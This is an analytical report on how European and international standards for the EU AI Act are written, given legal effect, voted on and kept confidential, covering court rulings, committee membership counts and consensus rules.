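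The citation raises the question of whether the presumption of conformity can cover Article 17. That article is in Section 3 of its chapter, while Article 40(1) attaches the presumption to Section 2. The European Commission likewise described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15 in the recitals of its 2025 request. The Omnibus did not change the sentence in Article 40(1). But it added a duty to request standards that help companies comply jointly with the AI Act and other product laws, and the new wording refers to a presumption of conformity for Sections 2 and 3.

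A provider can argue that the addition shows the legislature believes quality management is covered, but an authority can answer that the sentence granting the presumption does not mention quality management. Few companies are likely to test the point in court, since an inspector will probably give weight to a standard that the Commission requested, reviewed and cited for this purpose. Still, the legal effect of the first cited AI standard is less certain than that of the standards due to follow.

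### Objections to a cited standard

Under Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012, a member state or the European Parliament can object that a harmonised standard does not entirely satisfy the requirements it aims to cover. The Commission consults experts and decides whether to publish, restrict or withdraw the reference to the standard. It can also ask the standards body to revise the standard. The Commission also has to apply Article 11 if an authority acts against a single AI system and the Commission finds that a gap in the standard caused the breach.

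In 2015 the Commission published the reference of a standard for diggers and other earth-moving machines, but restricted the clause on the driver's field of view. Manufacturers could still use the visibility test in that clause, but doing so no longer gave a presumption that the machine was safe in this respect. Poor visibility endangers the workers around a digger more than the person who buys it.

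An objection has to show a conflict with the law. A government that thought an overall cap on wrongful rejections was unfair would have to argue that Article 9 rules it out; preferring a cap for each group would not be enough. Charities, trade unions and rejected applicants cannot object formally, so they would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to object.

### Common specifications

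If the standards system fails, the European Commission can write the technical rules itself. *Article 41*, which the Omnibus did not amend, calls these rules common specifications and allows them only if two conditions hold. First, the Commission must have requested a standard and met one of four problems: the standards bodies refused the request, they missed the deadline, the standard does not comply with the request, or it does not sufficiently address fundamental rights. Second, no suitable standard has been cited or is expected to be cited within a reasonable period.

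CEN and CENELEC have missed both deadlines for most of the requested standards, so one of the four problems exists. The other condition is harder to meet. The risk management standard is planned for March 2027, so the Commission would struggle to argue that it expects no citation within a reasonable period.

The ground concerning fundamental rights matters most for value choices because it allows the Commission to find that a technically sound standard still gives people too little protection. If the Commission refused to cite prEN 18228 for this reason and expected no better version soon, it could set its own criteria for acceptable risk. It would have to consult the Act's advisory forum, and a committee of member states would vote on the text.

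In medical law, a public authority has already set the sort of number that AI drafters have avoided. In 2022 the Commission adopted common specifications that set minimum performance figures for certain diagnostic tests, including HIV tests. The comparison is limited because an AI standard for all sectors has to cover many purposes, while a blood test has only one.

A provider that departs from common specifications must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. This is a heavier burden than the Act places on providers that do not follow a harmonised standard. Common specifications are also temporary. Once the Commission cites a standard covering the same requirements, it must repeal its own specifications, so the standards body's rules replace the Commission's.

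The EU is considering wider use of this instrument. The European Parliament's *Amending certain Regulations as regards digitalisation and common specifications (Omnibus IV)* (2026) summarises a February 2026 committee report on a proposal that covers several product laws but not the AI Act.

### James Elliott: a private text as part of EU law

For thirty years the legal status of harmonised standards was unclear. A building dispute in Dublin gave the Court of Justice the chance to decide it. James Elliott Construction had built a youth centre using crushed rock from a supplier, Irish Asphalt. Cracks appeared in the floors and walls because the rock contained pyrite, a mineral that swells when exposed to air and moisture. The builder paid for the repairs and sued the supplier for breach of contract. One question was whether the rock met EN 13242, a harmonised standard for aggregates under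 the construction products directive.

The Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret such a standard, given that a private body had written it. In *James Elliott* (2016), the Court held that it could, because a harmonised standard whose reference the Commission has published "forms part of EU law". The Court reasoned first that the standard has legal effects, since a court must consult it to determine whether a product enjoys the presumption. It also noted that CEN had written the text to implement the directive's essential requirements, and that the Commission had initiated, managed and monitored the process.

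However, EN 13242 remained voluntary, and the Court held that it did not bind the Irish courts in deciding whether the rock met the contract or was of merchantable quality under national law. An employer could likewise sue the vendor of a faulty hiring tool for breach of contract even if the vendor had followed every AI standard.

The Court also did not decide whether a standard could be struck down for making a choice that belonged to the legislature. The constitutional limits on delegating such choices are part of the debate on democratic legitimacy. The ruling did lead the Commission to check harmonised standards more strictly before citing them, because it bears some responsibility for their content if they are part of EU law. Industry groups have complained about the resulting delays.

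### Public.Resource.Org: who may read it

Standards bodies have long funded their work partly by selling documents. The ruling made this more awkward, because a reader may have to pay for a text that forms part of the law. DIN (2026), for instance, offered the German and English draft of EN 18286 from 149.80 euros.

In 2018 Public.Resource.Org, a Californian non-profit that puts legal texts online, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards. Three concerned toys, including chemistry sets, and the fourth described a test for nickel released by coated objects that touch the skin, such as jewellery. The Commission refused, saying that disclosure would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests, including their copyright. The EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021.

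On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment and annulled the refusal. EU rules on access to documents protect commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The Court found one here because the rule of law requires that people can learn what the law says. Harmonised standards are part of EU law, so someone may need to read them to check whether a product meets the requirements. The Court also recognised that the alternatives to a standard can be so costly and cumbersome that companies have little choice but to follow it.

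The judgment concerned requests to the Commission for documents it holds. It did not order the Commission to publish standards in the Official Journal or decide whether copyright can protect them, although the Court's adviser, Advocate General Laila Medina, had argued that copyright should not. A person who wants to read EN 18286 now has a strong case for a copy, while iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* (2026) still offers the earlier draft for sale. The reasoning is harder to apply to drafts because they have no legal effect yet, but readers can influence a standard only while it is a draft. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports a new request to the Commission about the drafting stage.

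In December 2024 ISO and IEC brought their own case against the Commission at the General Court, over its disclosure of European standards that reproduce their texts. The outcome matters for AI because some of JTC 21's documents, such as the logging standard ISO/IEC 24970, come from ISO and IEC. If one of these were cited, the public interest in reading it would be the same as for a purely European text, but the copyright would belong to organisations that the Commission does not fund to write EU law. In the United States, a federal appeals court held in *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023) that it was fair use for the same non-profit to post standards incorporated into law.

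EU law limits the tar and nicotine that a cigarette may emit, as measured by ISO methods. Dutch health campaigners objected that people inhale more than the test machines record, because smokers' fingers and lips cover tiny filter holes that the machines leave open. In an earlier case, *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (2022), the Court upheld the law but found that ISO standards could not bind the general public unless the Official Journal had published them. They could bind tobacco companies, which had access to the texts. The choice of measuring method determined how much protection smokers received, but most smokers had no practical way to read the standards that described it.

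### Trade law and international standards

Standards also gain force outside EU product law. The World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires member governments to use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations, unless a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate objective. A regulation that follows an international standard and pursues certain objectives, such as safety, is rebuttably presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

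In *EC – Sardines* (2002), Peru challenged an EU rule that reserved the name "sardines" for one European species. An international food standard allowed other species to be sold under the name with a qualifier, such as the country of origin. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled for Peru because the EU had not based its rule on the standard, although the standard could have protected consumers just as well. The Appellate Body placed the burden of proof on Peru, the complaining country.

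A government that wanted the EU to accept ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 could try the same argument. It would have to show that the standard could achieve the Act's aims, but the Commission has found the standard's concept of risk unsuitable for them. It would also have to show that the agreement, which deals with goods, applies to software supplied as an online service. Even winning might have little effect, because the Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019 and a losing government can now block a ruling by appealing. This doesn't apply if both sides have accepted the interim arbitration that the EU and some other members set up.

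The rule still influences countries' choices before any dispute arises. A country without its own AI law can adopt an ISO text with little risk of a trade complaint, but one that wants stricter protection must be ready to justify it. The values in an international standard can therefore become the starting point in countries whose experts had little part in writing it.

### Certificates and public contracts

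A company can also give ISO/IEC 42001 practical effect by getting certified. Certificates come from independent certification bodies, not ISO, under rules that include ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard for auditors of AI management systems. Auditors usually examine the company's documents first, then check whether staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced its certification in January 2025.

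An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the management system within a scope that the company defines. Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls, and a company may leave out those it considers unnecessary if it gives reasons. BSI's comparison marks the data controls, for example, as selectable. The certificate gives no presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

A voluntary standard may still be a condition of doing business. If large customers buy only from certified suppliers, a small vendor has to follow the standard even if no law requires it. In *Fra.bo* (2012), for example, a German association had withdrawn its certificate from an Italian maker of copper pipe fittings. Without the certificate, the company could hardly sell in Germany, where a regulation presumed certified products to be compliant. The EU Court of Justice held that the rules on free movement of goods, which normally bind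 states, also applied to this private association because it effectively controlled access to the market.

A city buying a benefits system can make a standard's recommendation binding on its supplier by writing it into the contract. Public buyers have less freedom than private ones, however, to insist on a particular certificate. The EU's 2014 procurement directive lets them refer to standards in a tender but requires them to accept equivalent solutions. The WTO's procurement agreement directs the governments that have joined it to base technical specifications on international standards where these exist. In the United States, a 1996 statute requires federal agencies to use standards from private consensus bodies instead of their own, unless this would be impractical or unlawful.

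### Safe harbours in US states

Some American states have safe harbour laws, which protect companies from liability if they follow a named framework. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a business sued over a data breach can defend itself by showing that it followed a recognised data security framework, such as the ISO/IEC 27000 series.

Texas applied the idea to AI in a law that took effect on 1 January 2026. Among other things, the law forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the generative AI profile published by the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It can instead comply with another nationally or internationally recognised risk management framework for AI, which could include an ISO/IEC standard.

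Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, named ISO/IEC 42001. A company could use the standard to show that its risk management was reasonable, and as part of a defence if it found and corrected a violation. The legislature later postponed the law from February to June 2026, before it took effect. California's 2025 law on the most capable AI models requires large developers to publish how they incorporate national and international standards, but following those standards does not give them immunity.

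The European Commission checks a harmonised standard against the law and cites one edition, while the Texas legislature accepted the "most recent version" of the NIST profile, and any other recognised framework, without further review of its content. In Texas, updates therefore reach companies sooner, but changes in values also take effect without a new vote. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its main AI risk framework. If NIST made similar changes to the generative AI profile, the conditions of the Texas defence would change too.

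## Who takes part and who is represented

The European Commission checks finished European standards against the law, but it does not choose who writes them. The writers come from companies, consultancies, universities, public authorities, unions and campaign groups, and their influence differs widely. A union official, for example, may read every draft but have no vote. Committee membership is therefore only a rough guide to whose interests shaped a clause.

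### Access, attendance, drafting and voting

Access means being able to get drafts and committee documents, and attendance means going to the meetings. Drafting means proposing and negotiating the wording, and voting means helping to decide whether the text passes. In CEN and CENELEC, only the national standards bodies vote. A national committee, called a mirror committee, settles each body's position.

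| Participant | Access | Attendance | Drafting | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational company | Through each national body it joins | Can send staff from several countries | Yes, in working groups | Helps to settle several countries' votes |
| Consultant | Through a national body | Yes, as an individual expert | Yes | Helps to settle a country's vote |
| European trade unions (ETUC) | Direct | Observer in the committee, expert in working groups | Yes, where it has the staff | None, but can file a formal opinion or appeal |
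| European consumer group (ANEC) | Direct | As for ETUC, with experts in every JTC 21 working group | Yes | As for ETUC |
| National union or consumer group | Through its national body | If it can spare someone | If the national body sends its expert | One voice in the mirror committee |

A company with branches in several countries can join the standards body in each of them. In *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, an anonymous expert describes how people from seven countries raised their hands to make much the same point and all turned out to have the same line manager. It is harder to tell whom consultants represent, because they do not have to declare publicly who pays them.

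Companies also have an advantage in drafting. A working group often starts without a draft and calls for contributions, and a company that already has an internal policy, such as one on testing for bias, can submit it. The closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to change.

### Two counts of JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory found 143 members of JTC 21 by searching LinkedIn and adding people described as members in other users' posts or in conference profiles. The last row of the table is the remainder after subtracting the four groups that the organization reported.

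| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55%, which is the basis for the claim that industry dominates.

JTC 21's inclusiveness task group sent the experts a questionnaire on 14 March 2025, asking about their nationality, gender and the interests they represent. According to the European Commission, the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. The Commission gave no percentages or response rate, and the results are on a platform that requires a login. The Commission also told the Ombudsman that it holds no official statistics, because the platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. Around the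 start of 2025, it had acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority.

Both counts could be accurate, because the treatment of consultants alone could explain the difference. If none of the 29 others works for industry, 65 of the 143 people are outside companies and consultancies. A self-employed consultant may well tick "independent" in a questionnaire. If seven of the 24 consultants did so, the non-industry group would grow to 72, a majority.

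The two counts also cover different people. The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200, so the LinkedIn search missed at least 57. If there were exactly 200 experts, the non-industry group would have a majority if 36 of those 57 were officials, academics or campaigners. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect bias in who lists their membership online, but consultants can win clients by advertising their committee work, while civil servants gain little from it.

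Unequal response rates could have a similar effect. Suppose 110 of 200 experts work for industry. If 40% of them and 60% of the other 90 answer the questionnaire, the replies come from 44 industry experts and 54 others, so industry appears to be a minority.

The LinkedIn count is better documented than the questionnaire, but 55% is too close to half to prove a majority when the figure depends so much on how consultants are counted. The count is stronger evidence that civil society has a small share. The questionnaire does not contradict this, because its majority also includes officials, academics and independents, who do not necessarily represent job applicants or patients.

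Neither count measures who does the work. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work in practice and at most five write the standards.

### The committees behind the votes

Some national bodies publish the membership lists of their AI committees, which are firmer evidence than LinkedIn. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry held more than half the places on the French, British and Dutch committees. Civil society held 4% of the places on the French committee and two of the 89 on the British one. These are only three of the 34 countries that vote, but France and Britain are among the most influential.

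Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. A delegation leader has to present the position the national committee agreed on, so Microsoft cannot cast Ireland's vote as it likes. The leader can still choose when to ask a question and how firmly to defend a point.

CEN surveys its members every year about representation in their committees across all subjects. For 2025, small firms had at least one representative in 88% of the national committees where the members thought their presence relevant. The figure was 77% for social interests such as workers, 53% for consumers and 42% for the environment.

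Even these figures are probably too high. Poland's standards body counts a group as relevant only to the committees it has already joined, so it reports full representation for every group. France's AFNOR found consumer organisations in 39 of the 113 committees where it considered them relevant.

### Four organisations with EU funding

Regulation 1025/2012 requires CEN and CENELEC to encourage the participation of small firms, consumers, workers and environmental groups. The EU funds one organisation for each interest. The grants below are yearly averages reported by the European Commission and cover work on all subjects. The number of groups comes from CEN and includes working groups and governing bodies.

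| Organisation | Interest | EU grant | CEN groups it could join in 2025 | Position in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | 215 | Experts in every working group; co-chairs the inclusiveness task group |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 | 236 | Appears mainly to monitor the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | 58 | Chairs the inclusiveness task group; active in several working groups |
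| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | €1.65 million | 212 | Leads the working group on operational aspects |

ETUC's grant comes to about €6,300 a year for each group if spread evenly, and ECOS's to about €3,500. An organisation with so little money has to skip most of the meetings it is entitled to attend.

SBS has the most influential position because its working group wrote EN 18286 and is writing the risk management standard. But some small firms develop AI systems themselves, and the maker of a hiring tool may want fewer tests and a higher limit on wrongful rejections, whatever its size. SBS can therefore make a committee more diverse without making it better represent the applicants such tools reject.

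It is hard to tell what the four organisations have changed in the AI drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* credits ETUC with active work on the risk management and quality management standards, and ETUC's *STAND Newsletter May 2025* (2025) lists a workshop to inform the one on risk management. But JTC 21 keeps its working documents confidential, so outsiders cannot trace a clause to the person who proposed it.

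Experience with other standards suggests that taking part has little effect on the text. Philippe Saint-Aubin, who represents ETUC, commented on a 60-page standard and found the union's suggestions in a single footnote, according to *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), a discussion paper from Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute. Chiara Giovannini of ANEC recalled six years of work that changed one line. However, David Filip, who leads an ISO working group on trustworthy AI, told the institute that even engineers are lucky if one to three of their lines survive editing.

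Lines of text may also be the wrong measure because participants can influence what a group works on. Filip credited Saint-Aubin with steering the ISO group towards decent work as a goal, when most members were thinking about industry and innovation. In a group on algorithmic bias at the IEEE, an engineers' association that also writes standards, people without a computing background suggested annexes on cultural differences and on the law in different countries. They also led the search for groups that the standard might affect but that the law does not already protect.

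The four organisations can file a formal opinion on a draft, a right that SBS gained only in September 2024. CEN received 57 opinions in 2025 across all subjects, 15 of them unfavourable. The responsible committee must consider an unfavourable opinion and reply to it, but the opinion does not count as a vote against the draft.

### Barriers and changes since 2023

The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed JTC 21 experts and civil society representatives, and held a workshop for organisations outside the committee. Few people took part, so the findings are better evidence of what the barriers are than of how many organisations face them.

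The eligibility rules exclude many groups. To join JTC 21 as a liaison partner, an organisation needs member businesses or organisations in at least four countries. Fewer than a quarter of the workshop participants surveyed met this condition. To receive funding as one of the four recognised organisations, a group needs mandates from organisations in at least two-thirds of EU states, and none of the participants surveyed had these.

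Time is a barrier even for those who qualify. Saint-Aubin estimated that each standard takes between two and ten hours a month. At that rate, following the thirteen documents planned for the AI Act would take 26 to 130 hours a month, and the upper figure is close to a full-time job. Some of ANEC's national partners lost their good standing under their standards body's rules because they missed meetings, and the body then disregarded their contributions.

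Some barriers to participation have little to do with industry. When Giovannini asked a coalition of fifteen groups working on AI policy how to reword unclear legal requirements, none replied. Saint-Aubin found that national unions care more about standards with a tangible effect on workers, such as those on health and safety. More funding would not help much if nobody in these organisations wanted to do the work.

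In a 2023 report on technical standards for new digital technologies, the UN human rights office described cost, complexity and closed procedures as obstacles for civil society. It also pointed to the weak representation of women and of countries in the global South.

JTC 21 has tried to lower some of these barriers. It created the inclusiveness task group in January 2023 at the suggestion of SBS and ETUC. The group meets monthly and produces a public newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers when CEN and CENELEC described it to the Ombudsman. ETUC reported that JTC 21 also issued two good-practice documents in March 2025, one of them for its working groups. ANEC has published a checklist that newcomers can use as a starting point for judging whether an AI standard protects fundamental rights.

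More organisations now take part. The European Commission (2025) named Algorithm Audit, the children's rights group 5Rights and the equality bodies' network Equinet among the active participants, and said such groups were far more involved than in other product safety work. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman found no maladministration and noted that the Commission was working to increase civil society's participation (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

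Deadlines have worked against broad participation. Gornet (2024) warned in *Regulation through standardisation* that the Commission's tight schedule would probably strengthen industrial and international influence on the standards. In October 2025, the board that oversees CEN and CENELEC's technical work asked JTC 21 to form small drafting groups for six of its most delayed texts. According to ETUC, these groups would consist of experts who were already active, and the full working groups would then receive the texts for information and final comments. Some experts objected, and JTC 21's chair drew up a plan to address their concerns.

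The decision made participation in drafting depend on past attendance, which put organisations with few staff at a disadvantage. It did not exclude unions or consumer groups by name, and ANEC's experts could qualify as active. A group that joined in late 2025 could still comment on these six texts but had little chance of helping to write them.

The EESC's *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, an opinion from the EU's advisory body of employers, workers and other groups, calls for adequate funding and simpler access for small firms, unions and civil society. By October 2026 the European Commission had proposed a regulation to replace Regulation 1025/2012. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), written for OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open source software, describes the proposal's new requirements on inclusiveness. Parliament and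 the Council still have to agree on the proposal, so it will probably come too late for the first AI standards.

### Which countries write the international standards

SC 42 gives each participating country one vote, while CEN and CENELEC also apply a population test in an enquiry. Luxembourg's vote in SC 42 therefore counts as much as India's. Participating members are expected to vote and contribute to the work. Observing members receive the documents and can comment, but cannot vote within the committee.

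The United States provides the secretariat for SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI. Other participating countries include China, Japan, South Korea, India, Canada, the larger Western European states and a few African countries, such as Kenya and Uganda. As of 2025, fewer than half of ISO's roughly 170 members had joined SC 42 as participants or observers. Most African countries and nearly all small island states were absent. A full ISO member outside the committee can still vote on a draft international standard, but by then the participants have settled most of the wording.

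Countries that adopt a standard they didn't help write may find that it omits their concerns. Suppose a standard on bias lists examples of groups at risk. Experts from countries where caste or clan affects hiring would probably suggest adding groups defined by caste or clan, while experts from elsewhere might not think of it.

A country can take part without its consumers or workers having a say. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that a vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42, and that employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA led some of its working groups. The EU-funded organisations have no automatic right to attend SC 42 meetings. None of the people who write the inclusiveness newsletter could go to the October 2025 plenary in Sydney in person, so ETUC relied on the meeting documents.

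This affects Europe because JTC 21 reuses international texts. In late 2024, more than a third of its projects closely resembled ISO/IEC standards, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Company employees edited six of the seven international standards with a named editor.

The dispute over the meaning of risk may show what a narrow membership can miss. An expert active in both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that nobody in SC 42 had challenged the organisational concept of risk until JTC 21 tried to use it for a law on fundamental rights. This is one anonymous account, and the concept was well established in ISO before SC 42 existed. But a committee made up largely of organisations that manage their own risks had little reason to question it.

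### What industry knows

The European Commission defends industry's central role by arguing that companies have much of the highly technical expertise needed to turn legal requirements into technical specifications, and that they are the main users of the standards. The Commission rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups because they would exclude every company that provides AI systems.

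Standards bodies have good reason to include industry. Someone who has never run a hiring tool may not know which events it can log, what storage costs, or why a test gives unstable results for small groups. Without that knowledge, they could write requirements that are impossible to meet, or that are easy to meet but protect nobody.

The argument for relying on technical expertise is weaker for value choices. ANEC once worked on an international standard for the maximum surface temperature of household appliances. Giovannini told the Ada Lovelace Institute that ANEC had collected evidence from burns hospitals that the existing limits were unsafe, but industry representatives preferred to keep them. Giovannini believed they wanted to avoid the cost of thicker or different materials. Manufacturers' knowledge of insulation costs and doctors' knowledge of burn injuries do not determine how much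 a family should pay to avoid a burn, and the manufacturers had a financial interest in the answer.

The vendor of a hiring tool knows what retraining it would cost but has no special knowledge of how many wrongful rejections are tolerable. Other participants have expertise that engineers lack. Adam Leon Smith, who represents BSI in JTC 21, said that a standard for banking would benefit from an expert on homelessness.

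JTC 21's experts seem to recognise this limit. Ansgar Koene, another BSI representative, told the Ada Lovelace Institute that the experts "dance around" phrases such as "appropriate level of accuracy" because they feel they have no right to settle them. Saint-Aubin likewise did not want standards to replace law, partly because unions in different countries want different things. Giving unions more seats might therefore not produce a cap on wrongful rejections, and even a balanced committee might lack the legitimacy to set one.

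But this restraint benefits the provider, which can then set its own limit without arguing for it. A consumer group that wants a limit in the standard has to persuade a working group and then enough national bodies. The provider would have this advantage even if both sides had equal numbers on the committee.

Outside review can sometimes correct the outcome. Most drafters of a European standard on lifts came from five large manufacturers, and the group chose a button colour contrast that was too low for people with poor sight. The Commission declined to cite the standard because it did not meet accessibility requirements. Reviewers could apply those requirements to the lift standard, but Article 9 gives them no figure for judging a provider's cap on wrongful rejections.

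## Consensus, openness and outside review

Experts in a working group usually settle a clause by consensus rather than by vote. The convenor, who chairs the group, judges when they have reached it. The number of seats each side holds therefore matters less than who keeps objecting and whether the convenor thinks the objection counts against consensus.

### When opposition counts

The usual definition of consensus comes from ISO/IEC Guide 2, which CEN and CENELEC adopted as EN 45020. Under this definition, sustained opposition on a substantial issue prevents consensus only if it comes from "any important part of the concerned interests". The group must also try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments.

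Someone has to decide which issues are substantial and which interests are important. In ISO and IEC committees, the leaders identify the concerned interests case by case. If an important part of those interests maintains its opposition, the leaders must try in good faith to resolve it, but they don't have to succeed, because objectors have no veto. If the opposition comes from anyone else, the leaders record it and carry on with the draft. A convenor could therefore treat ANEC's expert as a lone dissenter or as representing every consumer in the EU.

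### Who can keep objecting

The word "sustained" favours people who can attend every meeting. For example, a working group might discuss a clause on hiring tools at six meetings. Two company experts object to one part and two union experts to another. The convenor drops an objection if nobody is there to repeat it.

If each of n experts attends a meeting with probability a, at least one of them is present with probability 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ. The chance that the objection survives m meetings is

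[1 − (1 − a)ⁿ]ᵐ.

The company experts attend 90% of meetings because their employers pay them to, so their objection survives with probability 0.99⁶, or 94%. The union experts also cover other committees and attend half the meetings, so theirs survives with probability 0.75⁶, or 18%. Adding a third union expert with the same attendance would raise this to 45%, and funding the first two to attend 90% of meetings would raise it to 94%.

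Real convenors may be more lenient, for example by accepting written objections from absent participants, and colleagues often coordinate their travel. But the bias remains as long as absence makes an objection easier to close.

### Why the vaguest wording can win

Consensus can produce a clause that few people wanted, even when everyone attends. In the next example, twenty experts must agree on a limit for wrongful rejections by a hiring tool.

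| Proposed wording | Experts who prefer it | Experts who would oppose it to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly reject at most 2% of any group | 12 | 8 |
| Wrongly reject at most 1% of all applicants | 5 | 12 |
| Set an appropriate limit and justify it | 3 | None |

The group cap would win a majority vote by 12 to 8, but under consensus the third wording wins, even though only three experts prefer it. The others accept it because each side can read its own limit into the word "appropriate", and because they may otherwise get no clause at all.

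One advantage of this rule is that a consumer minority could block the twelve experts if they worked for vendors and wanted a much weaker cap, provided the minority kept attending meetings. The rule also helps prevent voluntary standards that most companies oppose and may ignore. But the compromise lets the provider choose the limit instead of setting one between the two proposed caps.

There is some evidence of a similar problem in the AI Act drafts. In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials and researchers reviewed all the drafts. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that the main problems were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fit together, and their structure and scope. It did not say whether the requirements were too vague or too detailed, or whether disagreement had caused the problem.

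The reviewers' checklist also limits how drafters can compromise. Under it, a harmonised standard should neither interpret legal requirements nor repeat them unsuitably. A clause may therefore fail either for copying the word "appropriate" from the Act or for explaining what it means. The safest way to meet both criteria is to prescribe a test that others can reproduce, which is also on the checklist, but no test can determine how many wrongful rejections are acceptable.

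### How the national bodies vote

Unlike the working groups, the national bodies count votes. A European draft passes if at least 55% of the bodies voting are in favour and the countries of those in favour have at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. Abstentions don't count towards either percentage.

If all 34 members vote, 19 must vote in favour. The 16 smallest countries could defeat a draft although they have only about 8% of the population. Germany, France, Italy and Spain together could also defeat one, because they have about 41%. If ten countries abstain, 14 votes are enough for the first test, so countries that lack the experts to form a view leave the decision to the others.

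The population test gives large countries more weight, but it does not measure what their people think. Germany's vote represents about 84 million people, and the members of DIN's AI committee decide how to cast it. Even if they are divided, the whole vote goes one way.

In SC 42, a draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.

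### Skipping the formal vote

In the normal European procedure, a country can support a draft at the enquiry, ask for changes, and see how the committee has dealt with them before it votes again. At a joint meeting on 14–16 October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC changed this for delayed AI drafts. Those that pass the enquiry can go straight to publication, and JTC 21 will deal with the comments in the next version. CEN-CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary, and hoped they would make the standards available by the end of 2026.

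ISO can skip a final vote when a draft international standard passes and the committee makes no technical changes. The AI decision also skips the final vote, but it is unusual in letting comments that call for technical changes wait until after publication.

The time saved could be considerable. EN 18286 appeared about six months after its enquiry closed, and its drafters spent much of that time on the comments. A draft that drew as many comments but passed its enquiry could be published before anyone revised it to address them. Providers would then build their procedures around the first version and might have to change them when the next one appeared.

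The decision also changes what a country can achieve by voting "yes". Under the normal procedure, a country that likes most of the risk management draft but wants Annex C, on fundamental rights, to be binding can vote in favour and press for the change. Under the new one, it can get the change into the first version only by voting against the whole draft, and only if enough others do the same. Countries that think a flawed standard is better than none are unlikely to take that risk. Objections about value choices are particularly easy to postpone because they seldom make a standard unusable.

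As of 21 October 2026, no requested AI standard had been published without a formal vote. EN 18286, the only finished one, needed the vote because its enquiry had failed. The standards on risk management, cybersecurity or logging could be the first to skip it.

### What an outsider can see

The enquiry is also the public's main chance to read a draft. Before and after it, access depends on the type of document.

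| Material | Who has access |
|---|---|
| Work programme, with titles and stages | Anyone |
| JTC 21's website and the inclusiveness newsletter | Anyone |
| Draft at enquiry | Anyone, through a national body; often free on screen, otherwise for a fee |
| Finished standard | Buyers; once cited, also people who request it from the Commission |
| Working drafts and experts' contributions | Participants and some Commission officials |
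| Agendas, minutes and list of experts | Participants and some Commission officials |
| Experts' employers and clients | Not recorded on the committee's platform |

EU law requires the standards bodies to publish work programmes, which show that a project exists but not what its drafters disagree about. ETUC's newsletters add news of meetings, deadlines and project stages. *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) refers readers to their national standards body for details of any standard.

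Under CEN and CENELEC's internal rules, working documents should stay within the bodies taking part in the work. Under their code of conduct, participants also may not reveal a speaker's identity or employer without consent, unless the official minutes include them. The minutes are not public either, so a union expert who hears three consultants defend the same weak clause cannot name them or their employers in a campaign without their consent.

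Readers who compare published versions can see what changed but not why. For example, a note on grading harm to rights disappeared from the definitions in the risk management draft. The minutes might show whether someone objected to the note or an editor moved it.

Price is a smaller obstacle, but it adds up. If all thirteen documents planned for the AI Act were priced like DIN's draft of EN 18286, the set would cost about 1,950 euros, and buyers would have to pay again for a new edition. National bodies set their own prices, so the same European text can cost much less in another country. Some bodies, including BSI and DIN, let registered users read drafts on screen for free during the consultation.

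Copyright determines what readers can do with a text once they have it. Experts assign CEN and CENELEC the right to exploit their contributions for the benefit of the national bodies, which sell the resulting documents. A company can keep using a policy it contributed, as long as this does not harm sales of the standard. A charity that bought the draft would normally need permission to post it online alongside its criticisms.

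### The reasons for confidentiality

In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission said that participants share the minutes and membership list among themselves, but that data protection and copyright prevent wider publication. It also called transparency a key principle of standards work, which the code of conduct makes mandatory for participants.

Data protection is a good reason not to publish an expert's name without a legal basis, but a weaker reason to withhold minutes with the names removed or anonymous figures on how many experts work for vendors. CEN and CENELEC could also ask experts to agree to disclosure when they join, as many public advisory bodies do.

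The commercial argument for withholding documents is strongest for drafts. A free, near-final draft could reduce sales of the finished standard, which help to pay for the committees. Publishing agendas should have little effect on sales, because an agenda is no substitute for the standard. When the Ombudsman raised the possibility of disclosing documents and membership, the European Commission replied that the effect on the standards bodies' business model would have to be assessed.

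Confidentiality can also help people speak freely. An engineer may admit that a test does not work, or accept a compromise their employer dislikes, if nobody will quote them. This would justify keeping individual remarks private, but not withholding the names of the companies whose staff wrote a clause.

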